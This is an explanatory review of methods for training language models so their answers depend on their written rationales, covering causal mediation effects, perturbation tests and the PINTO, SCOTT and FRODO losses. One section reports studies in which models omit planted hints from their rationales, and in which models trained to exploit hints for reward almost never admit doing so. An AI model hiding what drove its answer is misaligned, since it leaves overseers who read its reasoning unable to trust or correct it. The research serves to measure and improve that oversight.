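# Training language models so that their answers depend on their rationales: counterfactual and causal-mediation objectives

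## What it means for an answer to depend on a rationale

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. These models tend to do better on hard questions when they write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought or rationale, before answering. People also read rationales to find out why a model gave its answer and to notice bad reasons.

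Reading rationales this way assumes that the answer came from the rationale, and it may not have. A model can write a rationale and then give the same answer it would have given without one. Since 2022, researchers have tried to prevent this through training, mostly by changing the rationale or the question and using the effect on the answer as a training signal. Judging their methods requires separating three questions: whether the answer depends on the rationale, whether the rationale reports what influenced the model, and whether the answer is right. Papers use the word "faithful" for both of the first two, so a claim of improved faithfulness means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

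### Answers that come before the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls reasoning post-hoc when a model produces it after the conclusion is already settled. The rationale still comes before the answer in the text, but that order does not make it the cause of the answer.

One way to look for post-hoc reasoning is to test whether a model's answer can be predicted from its internal activations before it writes the rationale. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this in five small instruction-tuned models on four two-choice tasks. They took the activations at the last token before the rationale, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the averages to predict answers to new questions. On three tasks,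 the AUC was above 0.9 for every model but one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88, and this was also the task where rationales helped most, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

A direction can predict the answer without influencing it, so Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along that direction while the models wrote. This flipped answers more often than an equally large push in a random direction, and the rationales changed to match the new answers. After a push towards "yes" on a sports question, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a reasoning model (one trained to write long rationales), neither kind of push flipped many answers.

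In the same experiments, replacing the rationale with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. Substituting a rationale that argued for the wrong answer changed it more often. On spotting anachronisms, it did so in more than 50% of cases for every model, even though rationales help accuracy least on that task. A model can thus be misled by a rationale it doesn't need. Deleting the rationale and substituting a misleading one therefore measure different kinds of dependence, and training could plausibly increase one without the other.

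In long rationales, the answer may also depend on only one part of the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. The probability typically jumped to a high, stable value well before the reasoning ended, often within a single step, and the remaining steps did not change it. Stopping at the jump shortened rationales by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

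### The causal graph and its effects

Call the question X, the rationale R and the answer Y. The question shapes the rationale, and both are in view when the model writes its answer, which gives three arrows:

X → R, R → Y, X → Y

A question can influence a model's answer through the rationale or directly. Statisticians call a variable in the rationale's position a mediator, and the standard way of splitting an effect between the two routes comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, so patients on it take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. To isolate the effect through aspirin, an experimenter would withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken on the drug. This is rarely feasible with patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated,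 but an experimenter can easily rerun a language model with any chosen rationale pasted in.

Let X₀ be the original question and R₀ its rationale, and let X₁ be an altered question with rationale R₁. Write Y(X, R) for the score of the answer given a question and a rationale. Then, averaging over many questions:

- Total effect = Y(X₀, R₀) − Y(X₁, R₁)
- Direct effect = Y(X₀, R₀) − Y(X₁, R₀)
- Indirect effect = Y(X₀, R₀) − Y(X₀, R₁)

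Pearl subtracts in the opposite order. The order used here makes a fall in accuracy a positive number. It follows *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024), which applied the scheme to rationales, used it to measure real models and then built a training loss on it.

Their example starts with the question of whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The original rationale explains that one rules the sea and the other fire. The altered question replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and its rationale explains that both are sea gods. To estimate the indirect effect, one asks about Vulcan but supplies the rationale about Neptune. A model that now answers "yes" is following the rationale, and one that still answers "no" is relying on the question. "No" is the better answer here, since the supplied rationale discusses the wrong god and a careful reader would set it aside, but the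 measure counts that answer as a lack of dependence.

Now for some invented numbers. Take 100 questions, and mark every answer against the key for the original question.

| Question | Rationale | Correct | Drop from 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 80 | |
| original | swapped | 50 | 30 (indirect effect) |
| swapped | original | 70 | 10 (direct effect) |
| swapped | swapped | 20 | 60 (total effect) |

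The model depends more on its rationale than on the question, but the indirect effect of 30 and the direct effect of 10 do not add up to the total effect of 60. Pearl proved that the two effects sum to the total in linear systems but need not do so elsewhere. Here, swapping the question changes 10 answers if the old rationale stays in place and 30 if the rationale has already changed, presumably because the old rationale was holding the answer steady. "The share of the effect that passes through the rationale" is therefore not a well-defined quantity for a language model.

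When an effect is measured as a drop in accuracy, it cannot exceed the model's starting accuracy, so a model that starts with 55 correct answers has a lower ceiling than one that starts with 80. Suppose training raises a model from 60 correct answers to 80, and swapping the rationale makes half of its correct answers wrong both before and after training. The indirect effect rises from 30 to 40, although the model's reliance on the rationale has not changed. Accuracy also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, and opposite changes cancel out. A drop from 80 to 50 could mean that 30 correct answers were lost, or that 40 were lost and 10 gained. Measuring the probability of one particular answer avoids some of these problems.

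Paul and colleagues use the term "natural indirect effect" when the model under study wrote the rationales itself, and "controlled indirect effect" when GPT-4 wrote them for a smaller model. This differs from Pearl's terminology, in which a controlled effect is measured with the mediator held at a chosen value. Pearl's scheme has no controlled indirect effect, because holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect path. The smaller models' scores measure how they use GPT-4's rationales, which may differ from how they use their own.

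### Four ways to disturb a rationale

A perturbation is any deliberate edit to a rationale. Testing dependence this way takes less work than writing an altered question. Most later work uses the four tests that Lanham and colleagues devised.

| Test | The edit | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the rationale short and ask for the answer at once | The answer changes |
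| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the opening part and let the model continue from there | The answer stays the same |
| Filler tokens | Replace the whole rationale with dots | The answer changes |

A figure in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* illustrates four ways of changing a rationale, using 5!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 5. With the full rationale, the model answers 120. It answers 50 when the rationale is cut off after its first line, and 100 when the product is miscopied as 100. It still answers 120 when the word "times" replaces the multiplication signs, but answers 100 when a block of dots replaces the rationale.

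The right-hand column is the later convention, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, set it out. Lanham and colleagues counted changed answers only for early answering and adding mistakes. They scored the other two tests by accuracy, because they had other suspicions to check. If dots had improved accuracy, the benefit of a rationale might have come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, whatever the words. If rewording had hurt accuracy, the model might have been hiding information in its phrasing. Neither happened. Sun and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score, the probability of the original answer before the edit minus its probability afterwards. (Another family of tests leaves the text alone and makes the model unlearn what a step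 says.)

The original tests used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Dependence varied widely between sets. Removing the rationale changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dependence also had little to do with whether the rationale improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service examination, had the second-highest dependence of the eight, but rationales raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the larger one did, perhaps because the larger model could reach its answer without the reasoning.

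The adding-mistakes test counts a model as unfaithful if it detects the planted error and still answers correctly. Cox and colleagues concede that ignoring the error may be the preferable behaviour. Training a model to score well on such a test partly means training it to follow bad reasoning to a bad answer, so accuracy should be monitored alongside any gain in dependence.

### Turning a measurement into training

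Later methods use such measurements in one of three standard training procedures, the simplest of which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT adjusts the model to make each token of an example text more probable given the tokens before it. It minimises −log p(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the example text and p is the probability that the model assigns. To train for dependence, a researcher can sample many rationales, keep those that pass a perturbation test and train on them. The researcher can also supply a counterfactual rationale, one that supports a different answer, and train the model to give that answer. Because SFT uses only examples for the model to imitate, rejected rationales contribute nothing to training.

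Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses the rejected text as well. Each training item is a prompt x with a preferred text w and a rejected text l, and the loss is

−log σ( β log [p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)] − β log [p(l | x) / p₀(l | x)] )

averaged over all items. Here p is the model in training and p₀ a frozen copy from before training, the reference model. Each ratio records how much more probable a text has become since the start. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss shrinks as the preferred text gains on the rejected one. The constant β stands for how strongly the method holds the model to its reference. Each update weighs a pair more heavily the more wrongly the model currently ranks it, and Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.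 The loss looks only at the gap, so it can fall even while the preferred text becomes less probable, provided the rejected text drops faster. The original preferences came from people, but nothing in the formula requires that: Sun and colleagues sample several rationales for a question and pair the one that scores highest on a faithfulness test with the one that scores lowest.

Reinforcement learning works on texts that the model writes during training, scored by a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the variant most common in this field, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of outputs (64 in that work), each output receives a reward r, and its advantage is

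A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes every token of an output more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative. With four outputs and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that question. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. Using the group average instead saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained scoring model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check of the final answer supplies them. Researchers can add a reward term for dependence on the rationale, but every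 sampled output then needs its own perturbation test. Sun and colleagues stayed with SFT and DPO to avoid this extra computation.

### What dependence leaves out

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. When the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" is added before the question, the model writes four plausible sentences in favour of A, never mentions the professor, and answers A. If we replace this rationale with the one it wrote without the hint, it answers C again. Its answer depends strongly on its rationale, but the rationale omits the hint that changed the answer. In the graph, the hint is part of X and acts along the arrow from X to R. Editing R tests only the arrow from R to Y, so a model can fully satisfy a training objective built only on such edits and still leave the hint out of its rationale.

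Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added three kinds of hint to three sets of questions and looked at the cases where a small model switched to the hinted answer. By their count, at least 80% of the rationales did not mention the hint. They then split the hint's effect on the probability of the hinted answer into direct and indirect parts. For the direct part, they added the hint but kept the rationale written without it. For the indirect part, they removed the hint but kept the rationale written under its influence. With the professor hint, the indirect effect through rationales that did not mention the hint was reliably different from zero for every model and question set. The direct effect was generally larger when a metadata tag gave the answer away, while more of the effect went through the rationale when black squares marked the suggested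 option.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a rationale is a compressed account, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. This seems fair as a point about the word "faithful", but it is little help to someone reading the rationale to find out whether the professor swayed the model, since the omitted part is what they were looking for. Sampling more rationales helps in some cases. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned the professor was close to 90%, but with the other two kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference in the small models. The counts also come from a judging model that caught only 31% of the mentions that people found, so some of the rationales counted as omitting the hint probably mentioned it. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated their filler-token and unlearning tests on rationales without any of the hint's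 words, the findings held.

Hint acknowledgment, the share of cases in which a rationale mentions a planted hint that changed the answer, measures honest reporting more directly. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Earlier tests by Anthropic researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic wrote that there is no particular reason why a reported chain of thought must match the true reasoning, and that a model might in some circumstances actively hide part of it. These rates also depend on how cases are classified, and Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also cites a more troubling result from the earlier tests, that models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints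 for reward mentioned doing so in their rationales less than 2% of the time.

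## 2022 and 2023: the first counterfactual losses, PINTO and SCOTT

In earlier work, a rationale was usually a set of words picked out of the input. One network, the selector, highlights part of a document, and a second network, the classifier, predicts a label from the highlighted words alone. The label therefore depends on the rationale, but the selector can highlight the wrong words. Beers that smell good usually taste good too, so a model trained to judge smell from a review may highlight the remarks about taste. Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, addressed this by adding altered reviews to the training data. They used a language model to replace the words a first selector had picked with words that suited the opposite label, then flipped the label. For example, "smells great, tastes terrific" is paired with a negative version,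 "smells awful, tastes terrific", so taste no longer predicts the label. On reviews in which a beer's qualities were strongly correlated, the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked as being about smell rose from 45% to 62%, and accuracy from 79% to 82%.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, add a counterfactual term to the loss. They remove each word the model selected in turn, record how far the probability of the right label falls, and reward the model for large falls. To test this, they added a comma or full stop to the start of each training review, chosen to match the label 80% of the time. When judging how a beer feels in the mouth, the model selected 3% of the added marks, compared with 23% for the same model without the new term. When judging smell, it selected 38%, compared with 98%.

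A model that answers after writing free text lacks the guarantee these classifiers had, because it also sees the question and can answer from that alone. PINTO and SCOTT, both from papers with Peifeng Wang as first author, were early attempts to train models not to take this shortcut.

### PINTO: less confidence without a good rationale

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses two models. A frozen GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, writes the rationales after seeing seven worked examples. T5-base, with 220 million parameters, learns to answer multiple-choice questions from these rationales. GPT-NeoX writes a separate rationale supporting each option. If it wrote only one per question, it would in effect choose the answer itself, and T5-base would only have to copy it.

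The small model sees the question q, the full set of options A and the rationale for one option, and gives that option a score, the average log-probability of its tokens. Rescaling the scores so that they sum to 1 gives a probability P for each option aᵢ. The ordinary loss is

L(standard) = − Σ Q(aᵢ) log P(aᵢ | q, A, R)

where R is the set of rationales, and Q is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. PINTO adds a second loss, which its authors call counterfactual regularization:

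L(counterfactual) = − Σ Q′(aᵢ) log P(aᵢ | q, A, R′)

Here R′ is a spoiled version of the rationales, and Q′ is a noisier version of the label:

Q′(aᵢ) = (1 − ε) Q(aᵢ) + ε / (number of options)

With three options and ε = 0.3 (an illustrative value), the target is 0.8 for the correct option and 0.1 for each of the others. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

PINTO corrupts rationales in two ways and picks one at random for each training batch. Token masking blocks the small model's attention to the rationale, to simulate a model that ignores it. Token replacement swaps 30% of the rationale's tokens for random ones from the whole vocabulary, to simulate a model that misinterprets it.

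The noisy label is a compromise between keeping the full label for a spoiled rationale and switching to a wrong option. Keeping the full label would train the model to be just as sure without a rationale as with one, which is the shortcut PINTO is meant to remove. A wrong option would be no better as a target, since gibberish doesn't support any option. The softened label trains the model to give the same answer with less confidence, so the model needs an intact rationale to reach full confidence. But the correct option still has the highest target probability, at 0.8 against 0.1, so a model that fitted both targets perfectly would choose the same option whether or not it could read the rationale. PINTO therefore trains the answer's probability to depend on the rationale, and any test that only counts changed answers may miss most of that dependence.

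### SCOTT: wrong answers to match wrong rationales

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) went back to a single model that writes a rationale and then answers. It trained this model by distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate text from a large teacher. The teacher was again GPT-NeoX, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter T5.

Imitation only helps if the teacher's rationales are related to its answers. In a sample of 100 rationales from GPT-3, Wang and colleagues found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. A student model trained on such text could learn to treat rationales and answers as separate tasks.

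Their remedy was contrastive decoding. The teacher sees the question together with the correct answer a\*, and would normally write whichever token is most probable next. SCOTT instead chooses the token t with the highest value of

log P(t | q, a\*) + log [ P(t | q, a\*) / P(t | q, a′) ]

where a′ is either a wrong answer or a blank, and every probability also takes into account the prompt and the text so far. The second term favours tokens that become more likely because of the correct answer. For example, one question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With ordinary decoding, the teacher's case for "no" included the observation that "the back is not a fruit". With "yes" as the contrasting answer, it wrote that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain couldn't pick strawberries.

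Human judges compared 100 rationales per method on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated facts to answer. The rationale supported the answer in 48% of cases with ordinary decoding, 58% with decoding that contrasted the answer with a blank, and 63% with decoding that contrasted it with a wrong answer. The judges agreed with each other only moderately.

To produce a counterfactual rationale, Wang and colleagues tell the teacher that a wrong answer a′ is correct and collect its argument, r′. The student then sees the question and r′, and training pushes it to give the wrong answer:

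L(counterfactual) = − Σ log P(tᵢ | q, r′, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the tokens tᵢ of the wrong answer, so the student is not trained to write misleading rationales. The full loss adds this term to the ordinary loss, which trains the student to write the teacher's good rationale and then the correct answer. The student's input and output both begin with [Factual] or [Counterfactual] to show which kind of example it is. Paul and colleagues reused this counterfactual loss in 2024 as one part of their own method.

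### Leftover cake

One of PINTO's test questions asks where to put leftover cake. The options include a refrigerator, an oven and "quandry" (sic). GPT-NeoX wrote that refrigerators store food and that ovens bake cakes. A small model trained with the ordinary loss chose the oven, while one trained with PINTO chose the refrigerator. The table below shows how the two methods would have used this question in training. The rationale in its last row is invented.

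| Loss | Rationale the model sees | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, both methods | intact | refrigerator |
| PINTO's added loss | hidden, or 30% random tokens | refrigerator 0.8, oven 0.1, quandry 0.1 |
| SCOTT's added loss | "Ovens keep food warm. Thus, leftover cake goes in the oven." | oven |

PINTO trains the small model to be less confident when the evidence is removed from its rationale. SCOTT instead trains the student to give the answer its rationale supports, even when the rationale is wrong and the student could have detected the error. A student that detected the flaw in the argument for "oven" and answered "refrigerator" would incur a higher loss than one that answered "oven". SCOTT's training objective therefore has the same difficulty as the adding-mistakes test.

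The methods also differ in the rationales they need from GPT-NeoX for wrong answers. PINTO works best if these rationales are weak, since the small model has to tell good rationales from bad ones. Wang, Chan and colleagues expected them to be weak because correct facts seldom support a wrong answer. SCOTT needs convincing rationales for wrong answers. If the teacher can't supply them, the student may still reduce its loss by copying the answer from the last sentence, since many of the teacher's rationales end by restating it, as in "Thus, someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries". Such a student would follow its rationales very reliably without using any of the reasoning in them.

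### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Both papers measured faithfulness with leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), a metric for plain-language explanations from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). LAS uses a second model, the simulator, trained to predict the first model's answers. If the simulator predicts better after reading the rationale, the rationale presumably carries information about what the first model will answer.

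A rationale that simply states the answer would make the simulator's job trivial. Hase and colleagues therefore also ask the simulator to predict the answer from the rationale without the question. If it succeeds, they class the rationale as leaking. They work out the simulator's improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales and average the two figures:

LAS = ½ (average gain on leaking rationales + average gain on non-leaking rationales)

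In this invented example, 90 of 100 rationales leak:

| Rationales | Number | Predicted from question alone | Predicted with rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 60 | 87 | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 5 | 4 | −10 points |

LAS is 10. Without the split into two groups, the score would have been 26, the rise in the simulator's accuracy from 65 to 91. But half of the LAS score depends on ten examples. This can happen with real data, since Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on one set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time on a set of sentence pairs. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats a warning that the averaging can fail when leakage is frequent.

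The formula printed in *SCOTT* has no such groups and is just the simulator's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it. *REV* (2022) describes a similar measure, RQ, which also ignores leakage but scores predictions against the correct answer instead of the model's. If Wang, Wang and colleagues used the formula as printed, a student model could have raised its score by ending every rationale with its answer.

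Hase and colleagues checked LAS by predicting the model's answers themselves, in place of the simulator, on 600 examples. Their scores for individual examples correlated modestly with the automatic ones, at 0.29. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations had little relation to LAS and were best predicted by whether the explanation leaked the answer.

More importantly, LAS is computed without changing the rationale and running the model again, so it cannot establish that the answer depends on the rationale. Hase and colleagues tested some models that wrote an explanation to fit an answer they had already chosen. One of these, whose explanations had no influence on its answers, scored 4.3 on the sentence pairs, the same as human explanations, though with a wide margin of error. *PINTO* also tests a small model trained to answer first and explain afterwards. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science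 questions, its LAS was 12.3, compared with 13.8 for a model trained to explain first.

LAS also fails to detect influences that a rationale omits. In the earlier example of the Stanford professor, the rationale would let a simulator predict the answer easily, although it leaves out the hint. A high LAS thus means that the rationale fits the answer, which is weaker than the answer depending on the rationale or the rationale honestly reporting what influenced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a harder task, in which the simulator must predict the model's answer to a changed question.

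Hase and colleagues also tried training models to help the simulator while penalising leakage. With their more stable training method, leakage on the commonsense questions fell from 86% to 75% for one model, but only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

### What PINTO changed

Wang, Chan and colleagues trained and tested PINTO on four sets of questions and averaged the results of four runs. They mainly compared it with the same pair of models trained with the ordinary loss alone. The table also gives the accuracy of T5-base trained without rationales.

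| Questions | Accuracy, no rationales | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, PINTO | LAS, ordinary loss | LAS, PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.7 | 59.5 | 61.7 | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| StrategyQA | 58.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.9 | 56.7 | 58.9 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| QASC | 35.6 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 39.0 |

These accuracies are of historical interest only, since GPT-3 had already reached 73.5 on CommonsenseQA through prompting alone and current models score far higher than both. The difference that changing the loss made to the same small model still matters.

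Accuracy improved on all four datasets, although the StrategyQA results varied so much between runs that the gain there is uncertain. PINTO also did better than the ordinary loss when trained on one dataset and tested on another, with gains of 0.3 to 3.9 points across five such pairings.

The evidence for greater faithfulness is less consistent. The largest gain in LAS, 5.5 points on CommonsenseQA, appeared only when GPT-NeoX wrote the rationales. When GPT-2, GPT-J or GPT-3 wrote them, the gain was at most 1 point, though accuracy still rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points. With a stronger answering model, RoBERTa-Large, PINTO's LAS on CommonsenseQA was slightly lower than with the ordinary loss. On OpenBookQA, randomly leaving out the question during training raised LAS slightly more than PINTO did.

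The ablations suggest that most of the improvement came from token replacement. With masking alone, LAS was lower than with the ordinary loss on three of the four datasets. Wang, Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to random tokens disrupting the rationale's meaning more than masking does. Another possible reason is that masking trains the model to answer from the question alone, since the training target still gives the correct option the highest probability when the rationale is hidden.

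The PINTO paper also tested dependence directly by giving the small model rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for a different question with the same options. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by 2.6 points with PINTO and 0.9 with the ordinary loss. On OpenBookQA, it fell by 1.6 and 0.4 points. The paper takes the larger falls as a sign of greater faithfulness, which they are relative to the ordinary loss, but they are tiny in absolute terms. PINTO's model still answered about 59% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly with irrelevant rationales, roughly as many as T5-base did without having seen a rationale. Accuracy also hardly changed with the quality of the model that wrote the rationales. It was 61.1% with GPT-2 and 61.3% with GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The small model apparently answered most questions from the question itself. Since PINTO's softened labels train the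 model to give the same answer with less confidence, a test based on probabilities might have revealed a larger effect.

### What SCOTT changed

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested SCOTT on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, QASC and CREAK (true-or-false claims about people, places and things), averaging results over five runs. They compared their students with GPT-NeoX itself, prompted to reason before answering, and with students trained on human rationales or on rationales from ordinary decoding. The students trained with contrastive decoding generally had higher LAS than the alternatives, and adding the counterfactual loss raised it further. All the students were about equally accurate.

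The tests of dependence are more informative here because they involve editing the student's own rationale. Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced half of the rationale's tokens with random ones and had the student answer again. For students trained on human rationales, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by as little as 1.1 points, so those students were largely ignoring their rationales. They were also slightly more accurate than the others, which fits the idea that a shortcut from question to answer helps on this kind of test. Contrastive decoding made students more sensitive to these replacements, and the counterfactual loss increased their sensitivity further.

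In the opposite test, Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the student's rationale with one the teacher had written knowing the correct answer. Accuracy rose most for the students trained with both techniques. They present this as a practical benefit, since a person could correct such a model by correcting its rationale. The benefit is real, but a model that follows any rationale it is given would be just as easy to mislead. The teacher's rationales may also have stated the answer outright, so the gain could partly reflect copying.

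The counterfactual loss helped at every size, but larger students were more accurate and had a lower LAS. This trend agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that a larger model often changes its answer less when its rationale is altered.

### What the markers might allow

Wang, Wang and colleagues added the two markers to keep the student from confusing its two tasks, but the markers may also have let it limit its use of the rationale to the counterfactual task. During training, the Factual marker appeared only with rationales written for the correct answer, so the question and the rationale supported the same answer. They conflicted only under the Counterfactual marker. A student could therefore keep both losses low by using the rationale only when the input had the Counterfactual marker and answering from the question otherwise. In ordinary use the input has the Factual marker, so such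 a student would behave as if it had never had the counterfactual training.

If the editing tests were run with the Factual marker, they are evidence against such a complete separation. The counterfactual loss made students more sensitive to damaged rationales, which it could not have done if it had affected only their behavior under the other marker. But random tokens are a crude form of damage, and a correct rationale agrees with the question, so neither shows how a student would respond in ordinary use to a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Putting a counterfactual rationale after the Factual marker and counting how often the answer changes would test this, but Wang, Wang and colleagues don't report doing so. Nor do they report training without markers, which would make the student tell the two cases apart by reading the rationale, the skill the loss is supposed to teach.

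### A second team's results

Dai, Li and colleagues (2024) used SCOTT as a baseline for their own method in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*. They trained LLaMA2-7B on ChatGPT's rationales for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, and tested it on held-out questions from those tasks and on four other datasets. SCOTT's average accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 41.8% for plain imitation of the teacher, and it scored lower than plain imitation on all five sets. Training on the answers alone gave 48.2%. SCOTT also had a lower LAS than plain imitation, 32.8 compared with 35.3, averaged over two simulators.

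Dai and colleagues' test of SCOTT is not a clean replication. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, and they describe SCOTT only as adding counterfactual data. They probably left out contrastive decoding, which requires the teacher's probability for every candidate token. Anyone can run GPT-NeoX and get these probabilities, but Dai and colleagues used ChatGPT through OpenAI's interface.

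The choice of tasks may also have mattered. BIG-Bench Hard includes multi-step arithmetic and sorting lists of words. A rationale for a wrong answer to a commonsense question can be plausible, such as one for putting cake in the oven. But a rationale that leads to a wrong sum must contain a mistake or stop before the conclusion, and SCOTT's loss would train the student to follow it. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy did not fall on questions about everyday knowledge and facts, but this may not hold for tasks where each step is either right or wrong.

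## 2024: FRODO and causal mediation, from measurement to training loss

PINTO and SCOTT started from the suspicion that models often ignore their rationales, and introduced losses to prevent it. Paul and colleagues first measured the problem by estimating direct and indirect effects in twelve language models. They then trained smaller models with a loss that includes a version of the indirect effect, a method they called FRODO.

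### Twelve models with swapped rationales

The measurements used 500 questions from StrategyQA, 300 from GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems) and 175 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question needed a second version with a different answer. GPT-4 wrote the second versions for StrategyQA and the cause-and-effect questions, and the researchers discarded the bad ones by hand. For GSM8K, they replaced the numbers in each problem automatically. A model then wrote a rationale for each version, and the researchers swapped the two rationales.

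ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote their own rationales, which gives what Paul and colleagues call natural effects. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
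| Cause and effect | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Cause and effect | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT are long obsolete, but their different responses to swapped rationales still need explaining. On StrategyQA, swapping the rationale reduced GPT-4's accuracy far more than ChatGPT's, while on the maths problems it reduced ChatGPT's more. ChatGPT's direct effect on the maths problems was only 1.0, so it mostly kept giving the answer its old rationale led to, even when the numbers in the question changed.

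Paul and colleagues also write that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given an altered rationale. That figure matches the average of GPT-4's three indirect effects, which measure drops in accuracy, not how often the answer changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 43% of its starting value on StrategyQA, 26% on GSM8K and 40% on the questions about cause and effect.

To measure the controlled effects, the researchers gave other models rationales written by GPT-4. They tested ChatGPT with both these rationales and its own. On StrategyQA, its indirect effect was 15.3 with its own rationales and 2.6 with GPT-4's. On the cause-and-effect task, the figures were 21.1 and 4.6, while on GSM8K they were nearly equal. The controlled scores of the smaller models are therefore a poor guide to how those models use their own rationales. When the researchers checked GPT-4's rationales by hand,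 94% were correct on StrategyQA but only 65% on the cause-and-effect task.

The paper concludes that training on human feedback may discourage models from using their rationales. This conclusion rests mainly on a comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version. On GSM8K, the indirect effect fell from 27.5 in the original model to 1.4 in the chat version, while the direct effect rose from 8.5 to 36.7. But ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna, which were also trained on human feedback, had much larger indirect than direct effects on the same problems.

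Paul and colleagues also found that the indirect effect shrank as maths problems got longer. For Llama-3-70B, it fell from 66.9 on problems with two steps to 37.5 with six and zero with seven. They infer that longer rationales are less faithful. However, models usually get fewer long problems right, so their accuracy has less room to fall. The 300 problems also covered six lengths, so probably few were among the longest.

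### When correcting an error counts against a model

Paul and colleagues read GPT-4's outputs and found that it treated the altered steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones, which explains its low indirect effect on GSM8K.

In a hypothetical example, a question asks how many rolls there are on 3 trays of 12, and the swapped rationale says that 5 trays of 12 hold 60 rolls. GPT-4 objects that there are only 3 trays, works out 3 × 12 and answers 36. This is correct, so accuracy doesn't fall and the question adds nothing to the indirect effect. A model that ignored the rationale would get the same score. But GPT-4 had to read the rationale to object to it, and its answer may depend heavily on the correction it wrote. The experiment can't detect this because it changes only the supplied text, not what the model writes next.

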